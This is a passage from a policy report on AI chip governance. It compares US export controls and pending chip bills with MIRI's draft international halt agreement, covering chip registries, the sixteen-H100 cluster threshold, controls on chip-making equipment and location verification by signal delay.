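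Anthropic expects the opposite, that a large American lead would give Washington more influence over Chinese safety practices. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming lead could make Beijing think it is running out of time to act. In a 2025 report cited by Bauschard, FP Analytics warned that China might act against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work before the advantage became permanent. If that is right, the danger grows as the chip controls succeed. There is little evidence to settle the disagreement. The White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so rivalry has not ruled out all cooperation, but a hotline does not require either government to accept limits or admit inspectors.

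### Whether to deny chips or spread them

Supporters of American dominance disagree about whether to sell AI chips to China, and about what conditions to put on sales elsewhere. One side wants to keep as many chips as possible from China. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the Senate for Anthropic, said that access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. The following month, the Trump administration was moving to let Nvidia sell China its H200, a more capable successor to the H100. Amodei said this was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

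The other side wants the world to run on American chips. Jensen Huang and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, both argued for this in 2025. Programmers write software for the chips they have, so a country that builds its data centres around Nvidia will find it expensive to switch. Foreign sales also help to fund the next generation of chips. If the United States blocks those sales, customers may buy from Huawei, which then gains money and experience. The AI Action Plan adopted much of this reasoning for countries other than China. It called for exporting American hardware, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance, and warned that others would turn to rivals if the United States failed to meet their demand.

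In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei rejects the comparison with earlier technologies that this view depends on. He thinks AI will soon be the main source of a country's military and economic power, and that trade policy is the wrong way to think about it. He proposes a coalition of democracies that share chips and chip-making equipment freely with each other and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join if they met the coalition's standards. Anthropic also wants Washington to promote American AI abroad, so the two sides agree on many sales to friendly countries and differ most over China.

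The fear of helping Huawei can also be a reason not to sell chips to China. Anthropic describes a possible future in which Chinese companies use American chips at home, whether bought, smuggled or rented, which frees China to export its own older chips to poorer countries. Anthropic also says that Beijing's largest programmes to build a chip industry began before the American controls did. This weakens the claim that the controls created China's ambition, but it doesn't answer Sanne van der Lugt's point that the controls gave Chinese lithography a business case.

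Tracking could hinder efforts to spread American chips abroad, because foreign companies may not want to depend on hardware that reports to the US government, and may be even less willing to depend on hardware that Washington could switch off. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, a less powerful chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking features. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no backdoors or kill switches, and that building them in would damage trust in American technology. The episode shows that tracking can give a rival government an argument against American products, but it is weak evidence of how buyers elsewhere would react, since Beijing had its own reasons to steer Chinese companies towards domestic chips.

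Supporters of tracking reply that verifying chips' locations would allow more exports. An official who cannot tell whether a buyer will pass chips on to China has good reason to refuse or limit the sale. If the seller can show that earlier shipments are still where they should be, the official can approve the next one with more confidence. The Foundation for American Innovation, in *The Chip Security Act* (2025), calls the bill essential for spreading American AI around the world without helping adversaries. It says the bill does not require GPS tracking, automatic border limits or a kill switch. Chipmakers could choose their own method, including on-site inspections, and would have to tell the Commerce Department if a chip turned up in the wrong place.

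This is a good answer for countries such as Malaysia or the United Arab Emirates, where the main worry is that chips will end up in China, provided that officials approve more sales in return. The self-disabling chips that Hendrycks and colleagues propose would hinder smugglers more than chips that only report their location, but foreign buyers would also have more reason to avoid them. Someone who wants both security and exports would probably start with location reporting.

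The reply has little force for China itself. If Washington permits a sale to a Chinese company, a location check will only confirm that the chips are in China. The reply also does not cover rented chips. Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on export-controlled chips in Southeast Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, so officials who want to limit that access must find out who the customers are.

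### What chip tracking must deliver for an American lead

For this purpose, a tracking system would have to provide:

- A record of each controlled chip after export, including its resale, relocation and disposal.
- Location checks accurate enough to identify the country and frequent enough for BIS to stop the next shipment to a dishonest buyer.
- Losses that stay small compared with China's own stock, and much smaller still if the aim is also to keep chips from terrorists.
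- The identity of the customers behind rented chips, in foreign data centres as well as American ones.
- Agreement with allies on chip-making equipment and memory, because China could otherwise make replacements for the chips it cannot buy.
- Records that American officials can act on and keep secret, because publishing the gaps would help smugglers.
- Conditions that foreign buyers will accept, with low costs, quick licences and little exposure of commercial information. Those who most want to spread American chips would also rule out remote shutdown.
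- A regular estimate of China's total computing power, including smuggled and rented chips, for those who want to spend the lead on safety. Without one, they could not judge how far American developers can slow down before China overtakes them.

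## Deciding which chips to register and what to record

A chip registry is a record of AI chips, their owners and their locations, which officials update when the chips move. It is similar to car registration, where every car has a number, someone reports each sale, and a scrapyard certifies that the car has been scrapped. Supporters of a global halt and supporters of an American lead both want a registry, but they would register different chips.

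The difference goes back to 2023, when researchers published two early proposals. Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* described how governments could check that a company or another country was obeying limits on training. Chips would occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory, and developers would keep enough records to prove how they had trained those weights. Officials would also monitor the supply chain so that nobody could acquire a large number of untracked chips. This system needs a nearly complete registry because the copies saved by tracked chips reveal nothing about training runs on untracked ones.

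Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald, in *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, recommended a registry as one of several measures to help the US government enforce export controls. A registry for that purpose can have gaps and still be useful. For example, if officials find that a reseller cannot account for its chips, they can stop the next shipment to it.

### The register in MIRI's draft agreement

Article V of MIRI's draft describes in detail a registry that would support a halt. It must first define the chips it covers, which is difficult because some hardware designed for other work is also usable for AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that there is no sharp line between AI chips and other advanced chips, so they define the threshold by total capacity. The draft covers any group of chips that an owner could configure for AI work and whose combined capacity exceeds sixteen H100-equivalents.

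A group can be chips in the same place, chips in separate machines linked at more than 25 gigabits a second, or chips networked to share a job. Two standard servers with eight H100s each would stay just within the limit, but adding a third in the same building would bring all three under the agreement. Scher and colleagues chose 25 gigabits because it is faster than internet connections outside data centres, so ordinary people should not form a cluster by accident.

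Each government would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find these clusters, move them to declared sites and submit a register. The register would have to list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers or other unique identifiers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would have to update it at least every 90 days.

Serial numbers matter because, with only a count, an owner could show inspectors the same thousand chips at two sites. Each number has to identify a chip rather than a server, since technicians can move chips between servers. The connections between chips matter because, with the algorithms of 2025, training needs much faster links than inference does. An inspector who knows how a site's chips are connected can judge whether they could train a large model together.

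Article V does not list the owner among the details to record. The draft makes each government responsible for every cluster on its territory, whoever owns it, so the coalition would take a complaint to the government. Private companies could keep their data centres. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a larger monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues note that the US government could have to pay compensation if it took private property for this purpose. A national agency carrying out the agreement would still need to know who the owners are so that it could send them orders.

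The draft also bars governments from spreading their chips across more sites than inspectors can cover, and the Coalition Technical Body can order further consolidation. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors should be able to reach any cluster from an international airport within 12 hours.

Before moving AI chips, even within its own borders, a government must give 14 days' notice and wait for the technical body's approval. Inspectors may watch the move. If the chips cross a border, both governments must coordinate with the technical body on the route, custody and receipt. In an emergency, a government may move chips first and report the move as soon as practical.

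Quarterly updates would be far too slow without these transfer rules. Someone who removed 1,000 H100s the day after an update could complete seven training runs of 10²⁴ FLOP, the size at which the draft's ban begins, before the next update was due. Inspectors can compare the register with what they find, but detecting that chips have left requires cameras or people at the site.

Broken, surplus and retired chips stay on the register as working chips until the technical body certifies their destruction. Owners may not salvage or resell components without permission. Otherwise, an owner could report working chips as broken and keep them. The drawback is that data centres must store dead hardware until someone witnesses its destruction.

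A full register would also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues point to START I, the 1991 treaty that reduced American and Soviet nuclear arsenals. Under it, the two governments exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. This shows how rivals can share a register without publishing it, but each would still hold the other's list. Scher and colleagues see this as partly an advantage, because a government considering breakout would know that others could find and disable its chips.

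### Why the limit is sixteen H100s

The limit on unregistered clusters follows from the limits on training. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 runs at half its peak eight-bit rate, which they call realistic but optimistic. Sixteen H100s then perform:

16 × (2 × 10¹⁵) × 0.5 = 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second

At that rate they reach 10²² FLOP, the size at which a run needs approval, in 7.3 days. They take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, while 1,000 H100s take 11.7 days. People with unregistered chips could therefore carry out a run that needs approval without getting it, but a banned run from scratch would be impractical.

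The limit is less effective against further training of existing models, which the draft bans above 10²³ FLOP. Sixteen H100s could perform that much arithmetic in 73 days. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, according to Scher and colleagues, and had released the weights of many. Someone could download one of the released models and break the ban in about ten weeks without owning a cluster large enough to register. To make that run take two years as well, the coalition would have to set the limit at 1.6 H100s.

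Newer chips create a smaller problem. The draft's formula for H100-equivalents multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in each operand. A chip that trains in four-bit arithmetic can perform twice as many operations per second as an eight-bit chip with the same score, so sixteen H100-equivalents of these four-bit chips could reach each limit in half the time. But each operation is less precise, so the result may not be twice as good.

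Scher and colleagues did not set a lower threshold, partly because small clusters are hard to find and partly to spare hobbyists, few of whom own $500,000 worth of chips. The draft asks governments only to make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales of more than one H100-equivalent and to detect new clusters. Scher and colleagues considered registering every such chip and sale but decided against it because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have listed the clusters.

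That choice looks risky if buyers can collect chips gradually. A buyer could get 1,008 H100s through sixty-three purchases of sixteen, and the seller in any one purchase may know nothing about the others. Officials can notice the pattern only if someone records the small sales and connects them to the buyer. Article V forbids splitting up a cluster to avoid registration, but officials also need to know who bought the chips to enforce that rule.

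### How better algorithms lower the limit

As algorithms improve, sixteen H100s can achieve more in the same two years. MIRI's draft uses an estimate from March 2024 that the arithmetic needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a given capability needs 27 times less arithmetic after three years, and 37 H100s can train what once took 1,000. Sixteen H100s would then need only 27 days to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run that used today's methods.

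Scher and colleagues mention eight H100-equivalents as a possible lower limit. Lowering the limit to that level would offset less than eight months of progress at the threefold rate.

More recent evidence suggests that progress may have sped up. Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Loss on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, then by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

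This does not mean that algorithms are improving seven times as fast, because loss also falls when a developer uses more chips. Those extra chips do not make a sixteen-chip cluster more dangerous, so researchers would have to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of more chips before revising the threefold estimate.

Observers disagree about how to do that. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) thinks public information can largely explain the jump. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, using computing power it already had. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a commentator called Tenobrus, who believes that more efficient use of computing power is a very large part of the acceleration in AI research. Neither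 gives a figure for algorithms alone. Even if gw is right that the jump will not repeat, two years of research arriving together would be worth a ninefold reduction at the old rate, leaving officials little time to lower the limit.

Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes Anthropic's loss curve and points out that loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model to write code or solve scientific problems. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports that two broader measures of capability do not show the same break in trend. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

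The evidence therefore makes the old rate seem less reliable for planning, but it doesn't support a new one. The table compares the threefold estimate with two faster rates chosen only for illustration.

| Yearly fall in the arithmetic needed | Time until one H100 can do the work of sixteen | H100s needed in three years for what takes 1,000 today |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 2.5 years | 37 |
| Fivefold | 1.7 years | 8 |
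| Tenfold | 1.2 years | 1 |

A halt would slow this erosion if its restrictions on research worked. The technical body could also measure the erosion directly, because under Article XIII it would evaluate models from approved runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. If models of the same size kept getting better, it would know that methods were improving and could propose lower limits.

If the size limit for unregistered clusters were lowered, officials would have to find thousands of small clusters that nobody had needed to register. It would be easier to record every data-centre chip when it is first sold and to inspect only the large clusters. If the limit later fell from sixteen H100s to four, officials would already have a list of buyers. Keeping records on many harmless owners would intrude on their privacy, but less than searching their premises later.

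An export agency has less reason to worry that better algorithms will erode its rules. The rules already apply to single chips, and a better algorithm that both American and Chinese developers can use leaves the ratio of their capabilities roughly unchanged.

### What export enforcement records

American export rules put powerful AI chips in class 3A090 and the computers and circuit boards that contain them in class 4A090. Since October 2023, the main test for a chip has been whether its "total processing performance" is 4,800 or more, though the rules also cover some slower chips that pack a lot of computing into a small area.

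MIRI's draft uses the same formula, so officials could easily convert between the two systems. An H100 scores 15,840 and sixteen of them score 253,440. A chip that just reaches the export threshold has less than a third of an H100's capacity, and under MIRI's draft an owner could keep 52 such chips in one room without registering any. But an owner with thousands of weaker chips would have to register the cluster, even if no single chip fell into an export class.

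Export records leave out chips that stay in American data centres. An application for an export licence gives the location and user of the chips, and the *Chip Security Act*, introduced in the House of Representatives in May 2025, builds on that information. But an application shows only where the chips are supposed to go.

A later version of the bill would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to keep a current record of the location and end user of every exported advanced chip, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*. This power is in section 6(c), while most of the bill concerns checks on whether chips have been diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved this version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

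| | Register under Article V | Record under section 6(c) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips covered | Clusters above sixteen H100-equivalents, wherever their makers sold them | Exported advanced chips, including single ones |
| Main details | Location, type, number, identifiers and connections | Location and end user |
| Duty to keep it | Compulsory | Optional |
| Who holds it | Coalition Technical Body | US Commerce Department |

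Rehman, a blogger who supports a treaty to pause AI and claims no legal experience, argues that the record should be compulsory. It would help officials enforce current controls, and parties to a later treaty could use it for verification.

The argument about enforcement is strong. If a location check fails to find a chip, an official needs to know who last had it and where, so the checks would probably not work well without a record of this. If keeping the record is optional, the department could stop, and a two-year gap would be difficult to fill from old invoices. However, exporters would have to collect regular reports from foreign customers, some of whom might prefer a supplier that did not ask for them.

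How useful the department's records would be for a treaty depends on what they include. A location and a user's name would tell treaty officials where to start looking, which would help if they had only 120 days to compile a register. To match an entry to a particular chip, they would also need the chip's type and serial number, its transfer history and, if it no longer existed, proof that it was destroyed. Recording these details now would take little extra work, because the manufacturer already knows the type and serial number, and the owner can report transfers and destruction as they happen.

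Congress had not settled the matter by early December 2026. Rehman reports that negotiators were considering the bill as part of the annual defence bill, with a final text due that month. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills that committee members wanted in the defence package (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). China had objected in July to a plan to add three export-control measures to the defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). A record that began as part of such a package would hold useful data, but Chinese officials would probably want to check every entry before relying on it.

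## Controlling who may buy chips and chip-making machines

Officials can use a registry to see where chips are and export controls to determine who may have them. The United States already uses export controls to limit what China can buy. A coalition enforcing a global halt would need similar controls against countries that did not join.

### How an export licence works

BIS takes most of its powers from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, as BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) explains. The act covers exports from the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country.

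An exporter first finds the product's class, such as 3A090 for powerful AI chips or the subclass 3A090.c for high-bandwidth memory. The class and the destination determine whether the exporter needs a licence. If so, the exporter applies to BIS and names the end user, the company or agency that will use the chips. BIS may review the application under a presumption of approval, under a presumption of denial, or case by case. Depending on the country, selling the same chip can require only paperwork or be almost impossible.

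BIS keeps lists of foreign companies and people that it considers a threat to national security or foreign policy, and restricts what they can buy. A listed company could get around the restrictions by buying through a subsidiary, so in September 2025 BIS extended them to companies that are at least half owned by listed ones. It suspended the new rule that November as part of a trade truce with China, and has since prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

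US law also covers chips that never enter the United States. TSMC makes most of Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, and a server maker might ship them from there to Malaysia. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require a licence for that shipment because the manufacturer used American technology or equipment. For AI chips, the rule applies to every destination.

Anyone who wilfully breaks these rules risks up to 20 years in prison and a fine of $1 million for each violation. BIS can also impose civil fines of up to twice the value of a transaction, or bar a company from exporting.

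In 2009, BIS advised that providing computing capacity over the internet was not an export, which let Chinese companies rent chips they could not buy, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley.

### From the 2022 controls to the current rules

In October 2022 BIS began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips and advanced chip-making equipment to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. A year later BIS dropped the connection-speed criterion and relied mainly on processing performance, which brought both chips under the export controls.

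In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for AI chips worldwide, with countries sorted into tiers, and it created a controlled class for the weights of some advanced models. Chip companies and allied governments protested. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, but for the next year and a half companies could not be sure which parts still applied, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client guide from the law firm Morrison Foerster. The rule was the closest US law has come to the coverage a halt would need, although it too left out chips that stayed in the United States.

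The Trump administration also became more willing to sell to China. It restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, reversed that decision in July, and later agreed to consider sales of the H200 case by case. The H200 has the same processing speed as the H100 and more memory, so it counts as a full H100-equivalent in MIRI's draft.

Permission to sell the H200 in China has not led to steady sales. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia has stopped selling the chip there and has told investors to expect no revenue from the country. Nvidia still made $2.4 billion in China in its latest quarter from less advanced chips.

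The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. As an interim final rule, it applies while BIS collects comments, which are due by 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster report that it formally removes most of the diffusion rule, including the class for model weights. It restores earlier licence requirements for groups of countries that include China and much of the Middle East, and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk of diversion. Qualifying companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the exporter reports the transaction. The rule also begins to close the rental gap by requiring licences for chips that will serve large Chinese customers in data centres abroad.

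The rule also covers foundries. A foundry sees a circuit design and a customer's name, but the customer may be a front for a company that cannot buy AI chips openly. BIS therefore requires foundries and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced chips are controlled data-centre chips, unless BIS has approved or authorised the designer or they can show otherwise. The November rule leaves fewer ways to overcome the presumption, depending on where the designer or its parent company is based.

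BIS (2026) calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips" in its announcement and states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. It also commits the United States to promoting American technology around the world. The rule is thus part of a plan for dominance through gaining foreign customers as well as distance from China.

### Three bills in the defence package

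Congress could soon write some of these restrictions into law. Three bills have become part of the negotiations over the National Defense Authorization Act for 2027. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than half a century.

The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. Current policy already keeps Blackwell chips out of China, but the administration can change that policy at any time. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. Congress has a similar power over arms sales, but the president can veto its objection. If the chip bill works the same way, opponents would know about a sale beforehand but would need two-thirds of both houses to stop a president determined to allow it.

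The MATCH Act covers chip-making equipment, including machines from ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. Faisal reports that it would give partner countries 150 days to bring their own export controls into line. Presumably Washington would then apply its rules directly to their companies. The bill also covers servicing. A ban on sales would leave China with the machines it already has, but these need spare parts and specialist maintenance, so a ban on servicing could gradually reduce their output. Negotiators replaced an outright servicing ban with a requirement that companies get American permission to service restricted machines in China.

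The third bill, the Chip Security Act, would require location or inventory checks on exported chips.

*China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the AI Overwatch Act became part of the defence bill in July and that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House in September to remove or weaken the chip provisions. Senate Democrats pressed President Trump in the opposite direction when he met Xi Jinping that month, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

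By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, H.R. 8800, and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another, S. 4784 (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) urged the two chambers to agree on a single text.

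Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November over national-security concerns about a personal relationship, and returned 11 days later. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, he acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. The scandal and Huang's testimony to Congress revived the bills, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip sales?* (2026).

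Senator Tim Scott endorsed the three bills shortly before that hearing, which according to Faisal gave them the last approval they needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach them to the package, which negotiators might release within days.

In early December 2026 the bills were therefore likely to be in the final text but were not law. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House backing, got a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from that year's defence bill, which is a reason for caution. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Marketplace that there was up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defence bill because he wants the military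 spending. Scott's agreement probably makes passage more likely than Steinhauser estimated, although the details could still change.

### What Article VI would control

Article VI of MIRI's draft agreement would regulate the whole chip industry. The coalition would monitor AI chips from fabrication onward, so inspectors could count them at the factory instead of relying on sellers' invoices. Sales would be approved by default between members and denied by default to outsiders. The draft treats chip-making equipment more strictly than chips, and the coalition could also cap chip production.

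Monitoring has to begin in the factory because so many chips are produced. Based on Voronoi's figures, the five biggest designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025, or roughly 49,000 a day. If inspectors lost track of one in every 4,500, someone could collect a thousand unmonitored H100-equivalents in a quarter, enough for a banned training run.

Equipment is more dangerous than chips because it can produce new chips for many years. If a member leaves the coalition, the others know how many chips it has bought, but if it also has a working factory, it can keep making more where inspectors cannot see. Scher and colleagues define equipment as anything used to fabricate, test, assemble or package AI chips. Besides lithography machines, this includes tools that deposit layers of material, etch circuits and measure the results. A state would need all of these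 to build an independent supply chain, so the coalition could stop it by withholding any one that the state could not make itself.

A cap on chip production would give inspectors fewer chips to track and reduce what a government could seize in a breakout. It would also be one of the hardest terms to negotiate. If both countries stopped adding chips, China would remain far behind the United States, so its government would probably demand a larger share of new production. American negotiators would have reason to resist, because China could use those chips for training if the agreement collapsed.

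### Where the two systems agree and conflict

| | US rules in December 2026 | MIRI's draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Sales within the United States | No export licence | Monitoring from fabrication |
| H200 sales to China | Case-by-case review | Presumed approval |
| Blackwell sales to China | Blocked | Presumed approval |
| Sales to a hostile state outside the coalition | Blocked | Presumed denial |
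| Total output | No limit | Possible cap |
| Authority | BIS, under presidential control | Coalition Technical Body, subject to American and Chinese vetoes |

Much of the daily work would be the same in both systems. Officials have to classify chips by performance, examine the buyer, compare shipping papers with the goods and investigate resellers. They also depend on cooperation from the same few companies. BIS's presumption about foundry customers already gives limited control at the factory, and a treaty body could extend it by requiring the foundry to count every finished AI chip, whoever designed it. American officials could keep refusing sales to North Korea or Iran with little change.

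China would need equivalent controls over its own exports. It already licenses rare earth exports, so it has officials with relevant experience. However, American officials would have to trust Chinese officials to stop Huawei from selling chips to an outsider, and Chinese officials would have to trust BIS to stop Nvidia from doing the same.

The systems conflict over China, which is the main target of American controls but would be a founding member of MIRI's coalition. Under Article VI, a Chinese company buying Blackwell chips for a monitored data centre would normally get approval. If Congress enacts the AI Overwatch Act, a president who signed MIRI's agreement would have to persuade Congress to amend the act or wait for its ban to expire. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan.

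A presumption of approval might still give China less than it appears to. If the Coalition Technical Body decides on individual sales, the United States could veto every large shipment to China while formally accepting Article VI, and China could obstruct equipment sales to American factories in return. An agreement would probably need separate rules to limit vetoes over trade.

The American system is also easy to change, which helps a government competing with China but would worry a treaty partner. BIS can issue rules under the 2018 act without prior notice or public comment. Officials abandoned the diffusion rule after four months, and the restriction on subsidiaries became a concession in trade talks. China could not rely on an American promise to let it buy chips, or to deny them to anyone outside the treaty, if a new administration could withdraw that promise in a week.

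### What the controls have achieved

The controls have probably kept China's supply of computing power well below what its companies would have bought. Nvidia shipped 22 times as many H100-equivalents as Huawei in the last quarter of 2025. SMIC remains far behind TSMC, and Chinese chipmakers still lack EUV machines.

The controls do not explain all of that gap. Nvidia and TSMC were far ahead before October 2022, and Beijing has encouraged Chinese companies to buy domestic chips. The evidence that the controls had an effect is strongest for EUV machines, because Chinese factories had an obvious use for them, ASML was the only supplier and export controls stopped the sales. The evidence is weaker for chips because Chinese companies could smuggle or rent them, and some American chips remained legal to sell to China.

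The controls still allow large sales to China. ASML expects the country to provide about 20% of its revenue in 2026, according to Faisal. The MATCH Act is meant to restrict more of these sales, which help Chinese factories make chips with older techniques. Its supporters can reasonably argue that restricting only the best machines gives China time to learn using the others.

Critics answer that tighter controls would help Chinese toolmakers most. A factory that can buy a reliable machine from ASML has little reason to risk production on a Chinese one. Without customers, a Chinese toolmaker earns little and is slow to learn how its machines fail. Controls push factories to buy Chinese machines, which is what Sanne van der Lugt meant by a business case for Chinese lithography. China's mass production of immersion DUV machines fits this explanation, but it also fits Anthropic's point that Beijing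 was already determined to build the industry. The threat of future controls may matter as much as the controls themselves, since a factory manager who expects to lose ASML's service engineers will look for another supplier before they leave.

Even if the critics are right, the controls could still be worthwhile for a dominance plan. Suppose the controls lead China to develop a working EUV industry in 2030 instead of 2034. Until 2030, its factories lack machines they could otherwise have bought from ASML, so China has fewer advanced chips. After that, Washington can no longer stop China by withholding ASML's machines. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI to come before 2030 should accept this trade-off, while someone who expects a contest lasting decades has more reason to keep China dependent on foreign equipment.

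MIRI's halt could last for decades, so its supporters have more reason to worry that China might stop depending on foreign chip-making machines. As long as China belonged to the coalition, inspectors could monitor its new factories like any others. Today both the United States and China rely on machines from the Netherlands and Japan and on chips from Taiwan, which gives each a reason to stay in an agreement that those suppliers support. But if China had its own EUV machines, it could leave and keep making advanced chips.

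## Checking that a chip is where its owner says it is

Location verification is any check on whether a chip is really at the location given in its export licence or registry entry. Smuggling has given American officials a strong reason to want such a check. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The article is an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, who explains that factories outside the United States make most of the chips that American companies sell abroad. A chip may then pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and each sale is a chance to divert it.

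### Audits, certificates and hidden trackers

In an on-site audit, an inspector visits the data centre and compares the chips' serial numbers with the sales records. The chips need no special software or internet connection, so an audit also works at sites that keep their computers offline for security. But it shows only where the chips were that day, and an owner who knows the date can move incriminating hardware beforehand. Rehman objects that the Chip Security Act calls only for "periodic" audits, and argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspectors do.

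An owner can also certify in writing that every chip is accounted for. This costs little, but its reliability depends on who signs. A large American cloud company that lied would risk fines and its future supply of chips. Smugglers usually work through a shell company or distributor in a third country, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. That company imports the chips legally, relabels them, ships them to China and disappears, so its certification provides no assurance.

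US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in shipments they thought were likely to end up in China, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). This can expose a smuggling route, but a tracker in the packaging can't locate the chips once someone unpacks them.

Feldgoise and two CSET colleagues, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, compared five kinds of check: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation, which uses signals to work out where a chip is. Only physical inspections and signal timing, a form of geolocation, met all four of their criteria of being verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. The researchers then simulated the cost and results of both in more than 10 million scenarios, and inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar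 than signal timing. The simulations depend partly on guesses because nobody knows how much smuggling there is, but a result that held in every scenario probably does not depend on any single guess. CSET recommends signal timing as the main check, with inspections to follow up suspicious results.

### Three ways to locate a chip by signal

IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, compares three types of geolocation.

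| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning (GPS) | The chip works out its position from satellite signals and reports it | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about $200 can fake the signals, and they may not reach indoors |
| Nearby networks | The chip reports which mobile masts or wifi routers it can detect | 50 to 500 metres in cities | The public equipment is insecure, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
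| Signal delay | Servers in known places time the chip's replies | 10 to 1,000 km | The result is imprecise and depends on a network of trusted servers |

IAPS prefers signal delay, although it is the least precise of the three methods, because an owner can imitate the signals the other two rely on but cannot make a signal travel faster than light.

### How delay limits distance

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond. When a server sends a message and times the answer, the signal has to reach the chip and come back in that time, which gives a maximum distance:

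distance in km ≤ 300 × delay in milliseconds ÷ 2

Suppose a buyer says that a chip is in Singapore. A trusted server there sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it and sends it back, and the server checks the signature to confirm which chip answered. Light travels about 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 × 10 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. The chip cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore. A round trip between the two cities would take more than 17 milliseconds even over a perfectly straight radio link, and about 26 in glass fibre, where light travels about a third more slowly.

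A chip in Jakarta or Bangkok could send the same reply, so the reply doesn't prove that the chip is in Singapore. It may be enough for an export official who mainly wants to know that the chip is not in China. IAPS treats showing that a chip is not in China as a separate and easier problem than locating a chip anywhere in the world, and thinks a solution is probably worth adding to chips as soon as possible.

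A later technical outline, also titled *Location Verification for AI Chips*, builds on the IAPS study and on interviews with seven professors. It describes a working system in seven steps:

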